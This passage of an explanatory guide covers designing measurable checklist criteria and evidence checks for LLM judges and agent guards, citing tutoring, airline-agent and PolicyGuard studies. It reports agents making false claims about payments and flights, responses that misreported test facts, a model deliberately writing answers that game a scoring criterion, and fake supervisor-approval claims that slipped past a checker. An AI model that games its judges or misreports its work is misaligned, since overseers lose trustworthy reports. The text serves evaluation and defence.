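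With real students, models that were better at recognising hints got better results, since a critic can't remove a hint it doesn't recognise. Their agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.60 for GPT-5-mini, 0.42 for GPT-4.1 and 0.20 for GPT-4o. But GPT-5-mini also judged all the replies in this test, which may have given its own version an advantage.

Even the lower figures probably overstate the benefit. The original replies came from the live system, while the new ones came from three models that might give fewer hints even without self-critique. The researchers had also chosen half of the original replies because a model classed them as likely hints. Suppose a chatbot gives hints 20% of the time in every situation. If a researcher retests it only in situations where it has just given a hint, the rate will appear to fall from 100% to 20%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The simulated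 test avoided this problem by generating new replies for both versions.

Burleigh and colleagues did not systematically measure whether the replacement replies were still good teaching, so the harm from false alarms is unknown. The definition of a hint was also hard to apply. On the simulated conversations, all three experts initially agreed on only 44% of the replies, and the researchers dropped one of the eight real problems because agreement on it was no better than chance. They suspect that problem's criteria were ambiguous.

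### What makes a criterion measurable

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, list five properties that a judge needs in a criterion:

- It covers a single behaviour.
- Its conditions don't contradict each other.
- The judge can assess it from the available record.
- It describes high and low scores concretely enough to apply.
- It is clear about when it applies.

The criterion "The agent handled the change properly" fails most of these tests. A better one for an airline would be "Before changing a paid booking, the agent stated the new price and the customer accepted it". The vaguer a criterion is, the more a judge has to interpret it. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a judge whose rubric asks for a helpful and factual answer may approve a fluent reply that promises 60 days for returns when the shop allows 30.

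Measurable criteria can still be wrong. An item that requires the literal word "yes" has all five properties, yet it caused one of PolicyGuard's false blocks. Precise wording can also be easier to exploit. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers that would score at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion while violating its purpose. This worked in 46.4% of attempts on criteria they had derived from people's preferences, and less often on some vaguer rubrics. Adding exclusions and score limits reduced the success rate to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement between judges. Their method is not meant for absolute safety limits, so the five properties are more relevant here than the exact rates.

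Judges can also react to changes in wording that don't change the meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that changing a policy from strict to lenient reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, as it should, but that rewrites with the same meaning could have a comparably strong effect. Developers should therefore test a checklist item in several wordings before relying on it to block actions.

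### When an item needs outside evidence

A checklist item should require outside evidence whenever a record or program can verify the claim. PolicyGuard's advisory checker passed a payment because the agent wrote that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 charge, but the booking system rejected it for lack of funds. In another case, the checker accepted the agent's claim that a flight existed on a certain date. An item that required a lookup result would have exposed both errors.

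JevAct checks an agent's actions with programs and with questions that a model answers. In a single trial on 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50% without checks, 57% with only the questions, 68% with only the programs and 72% with both. Having the model reconsider every action once, whether or not the action was wrong, left its success rate at 50%. For gpt-oss-120b, however, reconsidering every action helped as much as the full system did.

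Programs are most reliable when they test something exact. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) explains that exact tests give no false alarms, and that all false alarms come from comparisons with an imperfect reference, such as an incomplete list of valid command options. A program that finds no match in such a list should return no verdict.

Some checklist items depend on the conversation, such as whether a customer agreed to a price. For these, the checker should quote the customer's words, and a separate model call should read them. A claim that someone approved the action earlier is not enough. When simulated customers falsely said a supervisor had approved their request, the advisory version of PolicyGuard handled 21 of the 24 forbidden requests correctly every time, down from all 24.

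Other items, like the tutoring system's hints, require judgment and can't be checked against a record. For these, a developer can only compare the checker's decisions with human labels, counting false passes and false blocks separately.

Evidence also has to match the requirement. In a sample of 101 incorrect actions from JevAct's development, 42 failed none of its questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request. When the evidence is a test result, the checklist item should state the requirement, the test and its result. It is safest for a program to copy the result into the form. In one experiment in Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported the facts.
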